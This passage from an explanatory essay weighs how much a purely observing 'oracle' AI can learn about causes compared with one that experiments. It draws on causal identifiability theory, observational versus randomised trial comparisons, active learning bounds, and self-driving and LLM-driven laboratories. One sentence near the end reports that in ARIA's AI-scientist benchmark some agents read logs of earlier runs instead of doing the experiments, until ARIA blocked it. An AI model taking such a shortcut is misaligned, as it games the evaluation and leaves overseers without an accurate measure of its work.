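In the theorem, "almost all" means that a causal model drawn at random has zero chance of being one in which a lower level determines everything above it, just as a dart with a perfectly sharp tip has zero chance of hitting one particular point on the board. According to Bareinboim's team, this holds for any smooth probability distribution over models, which is roughly one that spreads probability so finely that no single model has a nonzero chance of being drawn.

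A probability distribution that favors simple models isn't smooth. Solomonoff's method gives every program its own share of the probability, and a short program can get a large share. Suppose X is a coin flip and Y always equals X. In this model, experiments do settle every counterfactual question. A smooth distribution gives such an exact rule no probability, but a learner who prefers short programs would consider it early. People who expect nature to follow simple, exact laws therefore have less reason to be impressed by a claim about "almost all" models.

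But this helps only with the step from doing to imagining. In the step from seeing to doing, however simple the true model is, there is always a rival that fits the same observations but predicts different results from acting. Simplicity can at most make that rival improbable, though sometimes very improbable. If a short equation accounts for the correlations among ten variables, a hidden cause that produced the same correlations might take much longer to describe. Simplicity can't help us choose between models A and B, the two coins with opposite arrows, because they are mirror images with equally long descriptions.

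Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, calculated how much information observation can miss. One of the paper's constructions works like a circuit with a master switch, ten relays and ten lamps. All the relays copy the switch, and a lamp is on when the switch and every relay wired to that lamp are on. If nobody interferes, everything is on or everything is off, so a very short program can describe the records. Each relay may or may not be wired to each lamp, so there are 100 possible wires and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible wiring plans, all of which produce identical records. If someone chose the plan at random, an observer who watched forever would have at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of correctly predicting the effects of every intervention. Someone who could switch off one relay at a time while the master switch was on could work out the wiring by seeing which lamps went dark.

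A learner who prefers simple models would favour regular plans, such as one that connects each relay only to the lamp opposite. But regular plans are rare. Fewer than one plan in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full hundred. The preference helps only if whoever wired the lamps followed a rule. The basic laws of physics may well have a short description. Gene regulation in a cell arose through a very long series of accidents, so there is much less reason to expect a short description of it.

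The lamps are an extreme case because all the parts always change together. Emadi also shows that if each part has its own independent noise, so that every combination of on and off sometimes occurs, anyone who knows the causal graph can work out the effects of interventions from observation with almost no further information.

### What the records still rule out

Observation limits the possible answers even without any assumption about the graph. In the table that models A and B share, X is already 1 in half of all cases. Forcing X to 1 changes nothing in those cases. Y is 1 in four-fifths of them, which is 0.4 of the total, and 0 in the other 0.1. In the remaining half of all cases X was 0, and nobody knows what Y would have been if X had been 1. If Y would always have been 0, the chance of Y=1 under do(X=1) is 0.4. If Y would always have been 1, it is 0.9. The general rule is:

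P(X=1, Y=1) ≤ P(Y=1 under do(X=1)) ≤ 1 − P(X=1, Y=0)

Tian and Pearl show in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) that tightening these limits requires an additional assumption. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) credits the limits to work by Charles Manski and James Robins around 1990.

The same reasoning puts the chance of Y=1 under do(X=0) between 0.1 and 0.6. So changing X from 0 to 1 might lower the chance of Y=1 by as much as 20 percentage points or raise it by as much as 80. Without any data, the effect could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so observation has halved the range. For two yes-or-no variables, the range left by observation is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so without assumptions the records never show whether X promotes Y or prevents it. More data only makes the ends of the range more precise.

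Assumptions can narrow it, and some help much more than others:

| What someone assumes about the two variables | Chance of Y=1 under do(X=1) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| X comes before Y | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| X never prevents Y | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Y comes before X | 0.5 |
| X comes before Y, and they have no hidden common cause | 0.8 |

An oracle could report such a range instead of guessing. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) describes a neural network trained on artificial causal models to produce these ranges for new data, so nobody has to derive a formula for each problem.

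### How passive data can identify causes

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as proof that causal inference is impossible. The theorem supports the critics of the Scientist AI only if their claim keeps its qualification, "unless it makes assumptions about causes". Most of the work of epidemiologists, economists and astronomers relies on such assumptions. These researchers often have good grounds for their assumptions, though the observational data alone can't supply them.

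The invented drug shows how the most common method works. Suppose the records include each patient's blood pressure. Among patients with high blood pressure, everyone who took the drug survived, as did 70% of those who didn't. Among the other patients, about 2% of those who took the drug survived, as did 31% of those who didn't. About 24% of all patients have high blood pressure. Weighting the two groups by their size gives survival rates of 25% if everyone takes the drug and 40% if nobody does, the same rates an experiment would find. The method works here because doctors decided who got the drug based only on blood pressure and chance. If they had also considered how ill each patient looked, and hadn't recorded it, the calculation would have given a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

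**Time order.** Causes come before their effects, and an oracle would know the dates of most of the events it read about. But as the table shows, knowing that X came first doesn't narrow the range at all by itself. A barometer falls before a storm without causing it. Time order helps when combined with other assumptions, because it rules out reverse causation and leaves only hidden common causes to account for.

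The bell-curve example in the first section fits either causal direction, but noise with a different shape can leave evidence of the direction. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and Y is X plus an error spread evenly between −1 and 1. For any value of X, Y varies over a range of 2. If Y is 5, X can be anywhere from 4 to 6, which is also a range of 2. But if Y is −0.5, X must be between 0 and 0.5. A model in which Y causes X would therefore need an error that shrinks near the ends of Y's range, while the model in which X causes Y has the same error everywhere.

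Methods known as LiNGAM use this difference. Ibeling and Icard note that if all the equations are linear, none of the noise follows a bell curve, and there are no hidden common causes, then observation is enough to learn the whole model. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly. When *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* tested related methods on real pairs of variables with known answers, one of the best was right about 63% of the time, give or take ten points, compared with 50% for guessing.

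**Several environments.** Data from different places can show which parts of a system change together. Suppose that model A is true in two towns, but X is 1 in half of all cases in the first town and in 90% of cases in the second. Someone could describe the data in either direction:

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| *If X causes Y* | | |
| Chance of X=1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Chance of Y=1 when X=1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
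| Chance of Y=1 when X=0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| *If Y causes X* | | |
| Chance of Y=1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Chance of X=1 when Y=1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Chance of X=1 when Y=0 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

If X causes Y, only one thing differs between the towns. If Y causes X, three things differ, by exactly the amounts needed to make it look as if X caused Y. Guo and colleagues prove that data from enough environments of this kind can identify the true causal graph. They assume faithfulness, and that the process that produces a cause and the process by which it acts vary independently from place to place. The differences between the towns thus partly substitute for an experiment. The method still can't resolve cases with a hidden common cause.

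John Snow used a natural experiment to investigate cholera in London in the 1850s, comparing houses with different water supplies without changing anyone's supply himself. Two companies served the same streets of south London. One took its water from the sewage-polluted Thames in the city, and the other had recently moved its intake upstream. Neighbouring houses had different suppliers but otherwise differed in little that seemed to matter. During the epidemic of 1854, Snow counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among the first company's customers and 37 among the second's.

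When nature or an official influences a cause without fully controlling it, economists and epidemiologists treat that influence as an *instrument*. Suppose a health service sends a letter recommending a drug to half its patients, chosen by lot because it can't afford to write to them all. The letter raises the share who take the drug from 10% to 50%, and the share who recover from 50% to 58%. If the letter affected recovery only through the drug and put nobody off taking it, the 8 extra points must come from the 40% of patients who took the drug because of the letter. The drug therefore raised recovery among them by 8/40, or 20 points. If the letter also advised patients to stop smoking, this calculation can't isolate the drug's effect, because some may have recovered by quitting.

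The richest source of causal knowledge for a system that only observes is the published record of other people's experiments. Even a casual phrase such as "smoking causes cancer" conveys the results of many studies, and an oracle could reasonably assume that people usually get such things right. Critics reply that a system that collects causal claims from human writing is indexing knowledge rather than doing science.

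A reader can combine several reports to predict an effect before anyone has tested it. If one trial shows that a drug lowers blood pressure, and other trials show that lower blood pressure prevents strokes, a reader can predict that the drug prevents strokes. The prediction assumes that the drug doesn't affect strokes in some other way, and such assumptions can be badly wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In 1989 a randomised trial of two of these drugs found more deaths among patients taking one of them than among those taking a placebo.

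### What experiments assume

Experimenters need assumptions too. Someone who sets X has to assume that the action changed X and nothing else that affects the result. Patients who know they are getting a new drug may feel better for that reason alone, which is why many trials give the other patients a placebo.

The bigger problem comes when people apply a result somewhere new. In a second town, three-quarters of the patients might be resistant to the invented drug instead of one-quarter. There, 75% would survive if everyone took it and 60% if nobody did. The drug would raise survival by 15 points, although a perfect experiment in the first town showed that it lowered survival by 15 points. It works the same way in both places. To apply the first result to the second town, someone would have to know that resistance matters and how common it is in each town. An agent that ran the trial faces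 this problem as much as an oracle that reads about it.

Experiments can also discard useful information. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that two models can predict the same results for every experiment but different outcomes when nobody intervenes. In the first town, a trial that assigned the drug by lottery would find 25% survival with it and 40% without, and a regulator might ban it. But only the observational records would show that the doctors, who chose their patients by blood pressure, had been achieving 44% survival.

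Experiments can't settle every question about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose that half the patients in a trial survive with the drug and half survive without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. The survival figures fit both possibilities because each patient either took the drug or didn't. Ibeling and Icard prove that no assumption strong enough to answer all such questions can be verified statistically, even with unlimited experiments. The ability to act therefore gives a learner no general way past this limit.

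### Observational estimates against randomised trials

Researchers can test how well people's assumptions hold up in practice by estimating an effect from observational records and comparing the estimate with the result of a randomised trial.

Hormone therapy after the menopause is a well-known case in which observational studies and a trial pointed in opposite directions. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* recounts that a 1998 review of observational studies found that the risk of coronary heart disease among women who took oestrogen and progestin was 0.66 times that of women who didn't. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative reported on a trial of more than 16,000 women, in which those assigned to the hormones had 1.29 times the risk of those on the placebo.

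*Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* suggests that these studies were unusually vulnerable, because a woman's decision to take hormones may depend on many unmeasured things that also affect her health. One study that adjusted for socioeconomic status came much closer to the trials. But part of the disagreement had little to do with hidden causes. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the largest observational studies. Earlier analyses had compared women who were taking hormones with women who weren't. Many of the users had been taking them for years, so these analyses could easily miss women who had a heart attack soon after starting. Hernán's team instead treated the records as a series of trials, each comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who hadn't. The starters had 1.42 times the risk in the first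 two years and 0.96 times over the whole period. The uncertainty was wide (0.92 to 2.20 for the first figure), but these results were similar to the trial's. The team concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could explain most of the original conflict.

So the records had contained a better answer than people had drawn from them, which is encouraging for an oracle. But Hernán's team already knew the trial's result, and a fairer test would settle the method before the result was known.

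Wang, Schneeweiss and their colleagues came closer to that in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023). Their project, RCT-DUPLICATE, imitated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, they selected patients who would have qualified, matched on more than 100 characteristics those who started one treatment with those who started the other, and registered their plan before comparing outcomes. Four of the results show the range. They are given as hazard ratios, which compare how quickly the outcome occurs in the two groups. A ratio below 1 favours the drug under test.

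| Trial | Randomised result | Claims data before matching on patient characteristics | Claims data after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| CAROLINA (diabetes) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| PRONOUNCE (prostate cancer) | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| IMPACT (lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

In LEADER, matching removed most of a large bias. CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE are the most convincing cases because the team produced its estimates before the trials' results were public, and both estimates agreed with those results within the margin of error. In IMPACT, the claims data strongly suggested an effect in the wrong direction.

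Across all 32 trials, the correlation between the trials' results and the estimates from claims data was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely with those data and 0.53 for the other 16. The team split the trials this way after seeing the results, and had picked trials that looked feasible to imitate, so these figures probably overstate how well observational research generally matches trials.

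A larger comparison supports that suspicion. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 such pairs, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE, and found a correlation of 0.58. For the 62 closest imitations it was 0.83. The estimates had little bias on average, and in 79% of the pairs the difference was small enough to be due to chance, though wide margins of error make that test easier to pass. They also cite a later analysis of 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs, by Heyard and colleagues, which traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials that insurance claims capture poorly: treatment that began in hospital, patients who had to stop their existing medicines on joining, and drugs that took a long time to work.

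Observational studies that aren't designed to imitate a trial match trial results less closely. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* examined 29 reviews that compared observational studies with trials. On average the two nearly agreed, but 43% of the comparisons showed extreme differences, and in 18% the results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions. An oracle with thousands of observational estimates could therefore learn a good deal from them as a group, but it would have more trouble knowing whether to trust any particular one. It could give more weight to estimates from studies whose design resembles a trial.

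The most discouraging comparison comes from advertising, where the data are far richer than in medicine. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 experiments on Facebook, with about 7.9 billion observations and more than 5,000 facts about each user. Each experiment randomly divided users into a test group, who could see an advertisement, and a control group, who couldn't. Comparing the two groups gave the true effect. The researchers then set the control group aside and tried to estimate the same effect by comparing people in the test group who saw the advertisement with those who didn't, as a company that hadn't run an experiment would have to. They used two methods, one that matched people who were about equally likely to see the advertisement and a newer one based on machine learning. The table gives the median increase that the advertisements caused, according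 to each approach.

| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods greatly exaggerated the effect, because Facebook chooses which advertisement to show someone by running an auction that favours those the person is likely to respond to. Many of the people who saw the advertisement would therefore have bought the product anyway. Facebook doesn't keep most of the details of each auction, so the researchers couldn't correct for them. They call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem", and doubt that most companies' records would be any better. But they also describe a study by Tunuguntla, who built a separate bidding system, kept the details of every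 bid, and recovered the experimental result from observational data. An oracle that read Facebook's stored records would lack the same details, and its intelligence would be most useful for working out which of them Facebook should start keeping.

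## How much choosing one's data speeds learning

An oracle that tells Facebook which auction details to keep is choosing its future data, even though it never intervenes in the auctions. Learning theorists have calculated how much such choices can help a learner in simple problems, and chemists and biologists have begun to measure the gain in laboratories.

### Finding a boundary

Suppose a geologist has 10,000 rock samples from one borehole, in order of depth. A certain fossil appears in every sample below some depth and in none above it. The geologist wants to find this boundary to within a thousandth of the borehole's length, and examining each sample takes a day.

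A geologist who picked samples at random would have to examine about 1,000 of them before the nearest ones above and below the boundary were each, on average, about 1/1,000 of the borehole's length from it. It is faster to examine the middle sample first, which shows which half of the borehole contains the boundary, then the middle of that half, and so on. Ten samples narrow the boundary down to 1/1,024 of the length. At one sample a day, that takes ten days instead of nearly three years.

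In general, random sampling takes about 1/ε examples and halving takes about log₂(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error (Dasgupta, *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*). The gap widens as the geologist seeks more precision. With enough rock, locating the boundary to within a millionth would take about a million random samples or 20 chosen ones. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as an exponential speedup.

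Random samples become less useful because the geologist can increasingly predict what they will contain. The first 100 narrow the boundary's location to about 2% of the borehole, so about 98 of every 100 further random samples will come from depths where the geologist already knows whether the fossil is present. The sample in the middle of the remaining stretch always has an even chance of containing the fossil, so examining it yields one bit of information, the most that any yes-or-no question can.

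This saving doesn't require intervening in the world, since examining a rock doesn't change where the fossils are. If someone else had already examined all 10,000 samples and published the results, a reader could find the boundary without choosing which samples to examine.

### When choosing helps less

The geologist might instead be looking for a thin layer of volcanic ash that takes up a thousandth of the borehole and could be at any depth. Halving fails here, because a middle sample with no ash doesn't show whether the layer is higher or lower. Each such sample rules out only one of about 1,000 places. For an even chance of finding the ash, the geologist has to examine about 500 samples, and choosing them carefully hardly helps. But a layer that fills a tenth of the borehole takes only about ten random samples to hit, on average, and two halving searches of up to ten samples each will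 then find its top and bottom.

Dasgupta explains both cases with a single quantity, ρ. It is the share of pairs that a good question is certain to break up, counting only pairs of still-possible answers that differ by more than the permitted error. A question breaks up a pair by ruling out at least one of its answers. In the worst case, every learner has to ask at least about 1/ρ questions, and an ideal learner doesn't need many more. For the fossil boundary ρ is 1/2, and for the thin layer of ash it is about 1/1,000.

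Good questions may also be hard to find. In another of Dasgupta's examples, a rare kind of case would split the possibilities evenly, but the learner might have to search an enormous pool to find one. An experimenter who could create such a case wouldn't need the pool, which is one advantage over a learner who picks from existing material.

A learner that can choose its examples never needs more of them than one given random examples, because it can always choose at random, as *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) points out. Gwern's argument that an agent can always decline to act has the same form. This kind of argument is more reliable here, because asking about one more example can't do any damage.

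Wrong answers reduce the gain. Suppose the geologist misreads one sample in five. A single mistake sends the halving search into the wrong part of the borehole, so the geologist could read each chosen sample 15 times and go with the majority. If the mistakes are independent, all ten steps will then be right about 96% of the time, but the search will take 150 readings instead of ten.

Repetition can't help if the exceptions are real, for instance because an earthquake has mixed up some of the rock and no single boundary fits every sample. Both kinds of learner then need about four times as many examples each time the permitted error halves. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, proved that choosing examples still helps in every problem of this type, which had been an open question for two decades. But the saving is a fixed multiple that depends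 on how often the best available rule is wrong, and it no longer grows with the precision required. Roughly speaking, a learner that chooses needs a hundredth as many examples if the best rule fails in 1% of cases, and a fifth as many if it fails in 20%. Since most scientific data contain errors and exceptions, savings of this size are more realistic than the geologist's hundredfold gain.

### Questions that save computation

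In the geologist's problem, choosing one's data reduces the number of examples needed. In other problems it also reduces the computation needed, which can determine whether any machine could learn the answer.

A *finite automaton* is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and each symbol moves it from one state to another. When the string ends, it outputs yes or no, depending on the state it has reached. A learner sees only the strings and outputs, and has to work out the states from them.

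In the 1980s the computer scientist Dana Angluin devised a method, now called L\*, that learns any such machine by asking questions. The learner can enter any string and see the machine's output. It can also propose a complete automaton, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a string for which the proposed automaton gives the wrong output. Suppose the machine outputs yes when the number of 1s in the string is a multiple of three. It outputs yes for the empty string and no for both "1" and "11", so the learner might suppose that "1" and "11" lead to the same state. To check, the learner adds another 1 to each. The machine outputs no for "11" and yes for "111", so "1" and "11" must lead to different states. The learner now has the three states it needs.

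Each failed proposal reveals at least one state that the learner had missed, so a machine with 50 states takes at most 50 proposals. The total number of questions is manageable for a computer, because it grows only as a polynomial in the number of states and the length of the teacher's longest counterexample. The learner can also do without the teacher by testing its proposals on random strings.

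Learning finite automata is much harder for a learner that can't choose which strings to test. Kearns and Valiant proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that learning them from random examples is as hard as breaking RSA, a widely used encryption system, or factoring certain very large numbers.

Their proof starts from encryption systems like RSA, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt millions of messages and pair each result with the original. A learner that could generalise from these examples to new encrypted messages would have broken the code. Kearns and Valiant showed how to present the examples so that a fairly small automaton, with the secret key built in, gives the right answers. The rule is therefore short, and the examples contain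 enough information to determine it, but nobody knows how to extract it in a reasonable time.

Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit, because the proof assumes nothing about how the learner works internally. Someone could feed any successful learner encrypted messages and use its predictions to break the code, even if those predictions were only slightly better than guessing. This holds whether the learner expresses what it has learned as an automaton, a neural network or any other program that runs in a reasonable time. A superintelligence that could learn every finite automaton from random examples could therefore be used to factor enormous numbers quickly. If no feasible computer can do that, none can learn the automata either. Solomonoff's ideal predictor is an exception only because it has unlimited computing time.

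Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a large quantum computer could do it quickly. But Kearns and Valiant's method also works with other codes, as long as decrypting them with the key is simple enough. For science, it matters more that the theorem concerns the hardest automata and the least helpful examples. Nobody designed the laws of nature to be hard to decode, and many of them may be much easier to learn.

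Some kinds of rule remain intractable to learn even when the learner can pick its own inputs and ask about them. Angluin's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows this for general formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", and for combinations of several automata. The proof relies on the usual assumptions about encryption that stays secure even if an attacker can have chosen messages decrypted.

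Typing a string into a machine is an intervention, and picking from records is a poor substitute, because there are about 10³⁰ strings of a hundred 0s and 1s and a random collection is unlikely to include the ones the learner needs. But if someone else had run L\* on the same machine and published every question and answer, a reader could reconstruct the automaton from the list.

### Counting causal experiments

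*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many experiments it takes to find every arrow in a causal graph of N variables with no hidden common causes and no feedback loops. In each experiment, researchers set some variables at random and record the rest, and they collect enough data to know exactly which correlations remain. In the worst case, they need N − 1 experiments if they can set only one variable at a time, and log₂ N, rounded down, plus one if they can set as many as they like at once.

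For ten variables, that is nine experiments against four. The four can be designed by numbering the variables from 0 to 9 and writing each number with four binary digits, so that 6 is 0110 and 7 is 0111. Each experiment sets the variables whose numbers have a 1 in a different position.

| Experiment | Variables set at random | Variables left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 9 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
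| 2 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |

Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair some experiment sets one variable and not the other. Experiment 4, for example, sets variable 7 but not variable 6. If 6 stays correlated with 7 no matter which other variables the analysis holds constant, an arrow runs from 7 to 6. If not, either the arrow runs from 6 to 7 or there is no arrow. Experiment 1, which sets neither, distinguishes these two cases, because 6 and 7 would stay correlated no matter what else is held constant only if an arrow joined them. Every other pair also has a second experiment that sets either neither variable or only the one that the first experiment didn't set. The scheme would fail only for a variable numbered 1111, because every experiment would set it, but the highest number used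 is 1001.

All the experiments can be planned in advance. Eberhardt and colleagues also note that when researchers can set only one variable at a time, choosing each experiment based on earlier results doesn't reduce the number needed below N − 1 in the worst case. Using earlier results can help when the graph has few arrows, but the drop from nine experiments to four comes entirely from being able to set several variables at once.

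The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. Studying 1,024 genes would take 1,023 experiments if each set one gene, but only 11 if each could set any number. Those 11 would typically set about half the genes at once, which few cells would survive. With a limit of 16 genes per experiment, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives 191 experiments. Living cells are also full of feedback loops, which the theorem excludes, and each experiment may need a great many cells to show which correlations remain.

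### When one step depends on another

Feedback is most valuable when a learner has to get several steps right before seeing anything informative. Suppose a chemist is looking for a ten-step synthesis, and only one of four possible reagents works at each step. The chemist can see whether a step has worked, but a wrong reagent ruins the batch.

If a robot picks every reagent at random, about one batch in a million (4¹⁰) will reach the end. A chemist who remembers which reagents worked will make at most three mistakes at each step, and so will finish within 31 batches.

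| Steps in the synthesis | Random batches needed for one success, on average | Most batches needed when learning from each result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 31 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 61 |

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this. They consider tasks with S possible situations, A actions in each and H steps. Someone fixes a rule for choosing actions before any data arrive, and a learner then studies the records it produces. Even with the best such rule, the number of attempts needed in the worst case grows in proportion to

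A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

where ε is how far the learner may fall short of the best possible performance. The number of attempts thus rises exponentially with the number of steps, as long as there are enough different situations. A learner that adjusts its actions as results arrive needs a number that grows only as a polynomial.

The curse doesn't apply to every kind of passive data. If a task has only one step, such as giving each patient one of four drugs, a fixed plan of random assignment does about as well as an adaptive one. Xiao and colleagues also point out that in problems with a limited number of situations, the exponential growth disappears if the experimenter can start directly from any of them. Greater power to intervene can thus replace feedback. For example, a chemist who could buy the product of every intermediate step would need only 40 tests, four at each step, and could plan them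 all in advance.

The scientific literature also differs from the robot's records in containing many finished syntheses, because chemists found them step by step and published the ones that worked. An oracle that reads it therefore benefits from the feedback those chemists received. Xiao and colleagues observe that the promising results in learning from fixed records almost always involve data from a skilled performer with some random variation added. They also prove that collecting data with a nearly optimal rule doesn't remove the curse in the worst case, since that rule may never try what a better one would do. An oracle asked for an entirely new ten-step synthesis could face the same problem as someone reading the robot's records, unless it knew enough chemistry to rule out most of the wrong reagents beforehand.

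### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In 2004, Ross King and colleagues used a real laboratory to test the value of choosing experiments. Their "robot scientist" grew strains of yeast that each lacked one gene, supplied them with different nutrients, and used the results to work out what the missing genes did. It chose experiments by weighing how well each would separate the remaining hypotheses against its cost. This strategy cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The robot did about as well as people given the same task. Its successor, Adam, later identified genes that encode several yeast enzymes.

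Such systems, now called self-driving laboratories, have since become common in chemistry and materials science. Most use Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts how well each untried recipe will work and estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and a formula then picks the recipe most worth trying. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published measurements of how much this helps. The median system needed a sixth as many experiments as the method it was compared with to reach the same performance, and the reductions ranged from a factor of 1.3 to 100.

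The studies usually compared these systems with random sampling, which few chemists would use. Even so, someone who tries recipes at random has an even chance of finding one in the top 1% after 69 attempts, whether a recipe has three ingredients or thirty. A sixfold saving would reduce that to about 12. The advantage over random sampling peaks after about 10 to 20 experiments for each variable the system can adjust, then declines because random sampling eventually finds good recipes too. It also tends to be larger with more variables. Only about 40% of the articles on self-driving laboratories that the team found measured any benefit, so the typical system may do worse than the published median.

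A few studies compared algorithms with people. In one that Adesiji and colleagues describe, 50 expert chemists and an optimiser each tried to raise the yield of the same reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they could use their knowledge of chemistry, which the optimiser lacked. By the fifteenth experiment the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

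The chemists and the optimiser chose from a table of reactions that other researchers had already run. Most of the benchmarks in the review work this way. The program retrieves one result at a time from a finished data set. In a data set of 2,121 catalysts, for example, the best methods needed up to 20 times fewer requests than random sampling. Nobody runs new experiments, so these savings come purely from selecting data. They matter only when results are expensive to obtain, since anyone with the whole table could look up the best entry.

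Language models can now design experiments too. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to improve cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a tube with the contents of broken-up cells. GPT-5 designed 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe ($698), and produced 27% more protein per litre. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that "the bottleneck is iteration" in much of the life sciences, and that laboratories like this could remove it.

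Smith and colleagues compared GPT-5's mixtures with another team's published recipe. They didn't report how well random mixtures, a Bayesian optimiser or human experts would have done with the same robots and the same number of attempts, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's choices. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, but before that round the team had improved the DNA and the cell extract, and had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the rival recipe. The laboratory's protocol also fixed the amounts of DNA and cell extract in every mixture, at lower levels than in the published recipe. These two ingredients account for more than 90% of that recipe's cost, so part of the saving came from settings that GPT-5 didn't choose.

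GPT-5's reading seems to have helped as well. Before it saw the rival paper, it suggested several of the ingredients that paper's savings depended on, including ribose and a cheaper form of RNA's building blocks. A system that already knows a lot of chemistry needs to try fewer mixtures.

It is difficult in a real laboratory to separate what a model discovers from what it has read. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, tried to do so in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). It built five virtual worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five invented rules unlike those on Earth, so a model couldn't have read about them. A system called Albert, made up of several copies of a language model with different roles, explored each world with three to six virtual instruments for up to 24 hours and then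 submitted a theory.

With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one of the causal relationships. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal relationship but only two of the chemistry rules. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, genetics and physics worlds. These are the best of three runs for each world, and ARIA didn't penalize false rules, so a scientist relying on a single run would do worse.

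The results show that a language model can find rules that aren't in its training data if it can experiment. But ARIA compared the models only with one another, not with people, random experiments, or a model that received the same measurements without choosing them. In early runs, though, some of the agents found and read the logs of previous attempts instead of repeating the experiments. ARIA blocked this because it would have spoiled the benchmark, but acknowledged that old logs are useful evidence.

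ARIA also set Albert a practical problem, mixing 40 ingredients to make the best possible material at the lowest experimental cost. This problem had an outside reference, an optimiser that the staff wrote with a coding tool after studying the task. Models that could write their own optimisation programs, or had access to good strategies from earlier runs, did surprisingly little better than models that could only use the instruments.

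### Selecting, intervening and having goals

The savings come from different abilities, and a learner doesn't always need to see earlier results before making its next choice.

| Problem | What produces the saving | Does the next choice depend on earlier results? |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil boundary | Selecting which samples to examine | Yes |
| Finite automaton | Making inputs to order | Yes |
| Causal graph of ten variables | Setting several variables at once | No |
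| Ten-step synthesis | Learning from each failure | Yes, unless the chemist can start at any step |
| Laboratory recipes | Selecting which recipes to test | Yes |

None of the theoretical gains requires a system with goals in the world. Halving, L\* and the four causal experiments are procedures for choosing questions, and an oracle could carry them out while someone else supplied the answers. Xiao and colleagues cite methods that explore an environment without a reward and collect enough data to work out good behaviour for any reward specified later. A self-driving laboratory does have a target, such as cheap protein, but people set it, and Bayesian optimisation uses it only as a number in the formula that ranks recipes. GPT-5 and Albert behaved more like agents. Neither test included a system that only proposed experiments and left people to decide whether to run them, so there is no evidence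 that their agency made them learn faster.

The delay from human approval would depend more on the number of rounds than on the number of experiments. GPT-5's 29,527 mixtures took six rounds, while the ten-step synthesis might need 31 rounds and learning a large automaton could take thousands.

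## Whether the learner must do the acting itself

A well-chosen experiment produces good data, but whoever chose it may also learn something from choosing it. If so, an oracle that only reads the results would learn less than the system that chose and ran the experiment, even if both had the same data.

Comparing a learner who chooses with one who gets random data can't show whether this happens, because the two receive different data. Psychologists therefore use a *yoked design*, in which one learner chooses the actions and a partner receives the same data without choosing. Suppose one student picks 20 pairs of chemicals to mix and records the results in a notebook. A second student reads the notebook one line at a time, and a third reads about 20 mixtures picked at random. On a test, the three score 80%, 60% and 50%. The second student beats the third by 10 points because the notebook contains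 better data. The first beats the second by 20 points with the same data, so that gap must come from doing the choosing.

### Kittens in a carousel

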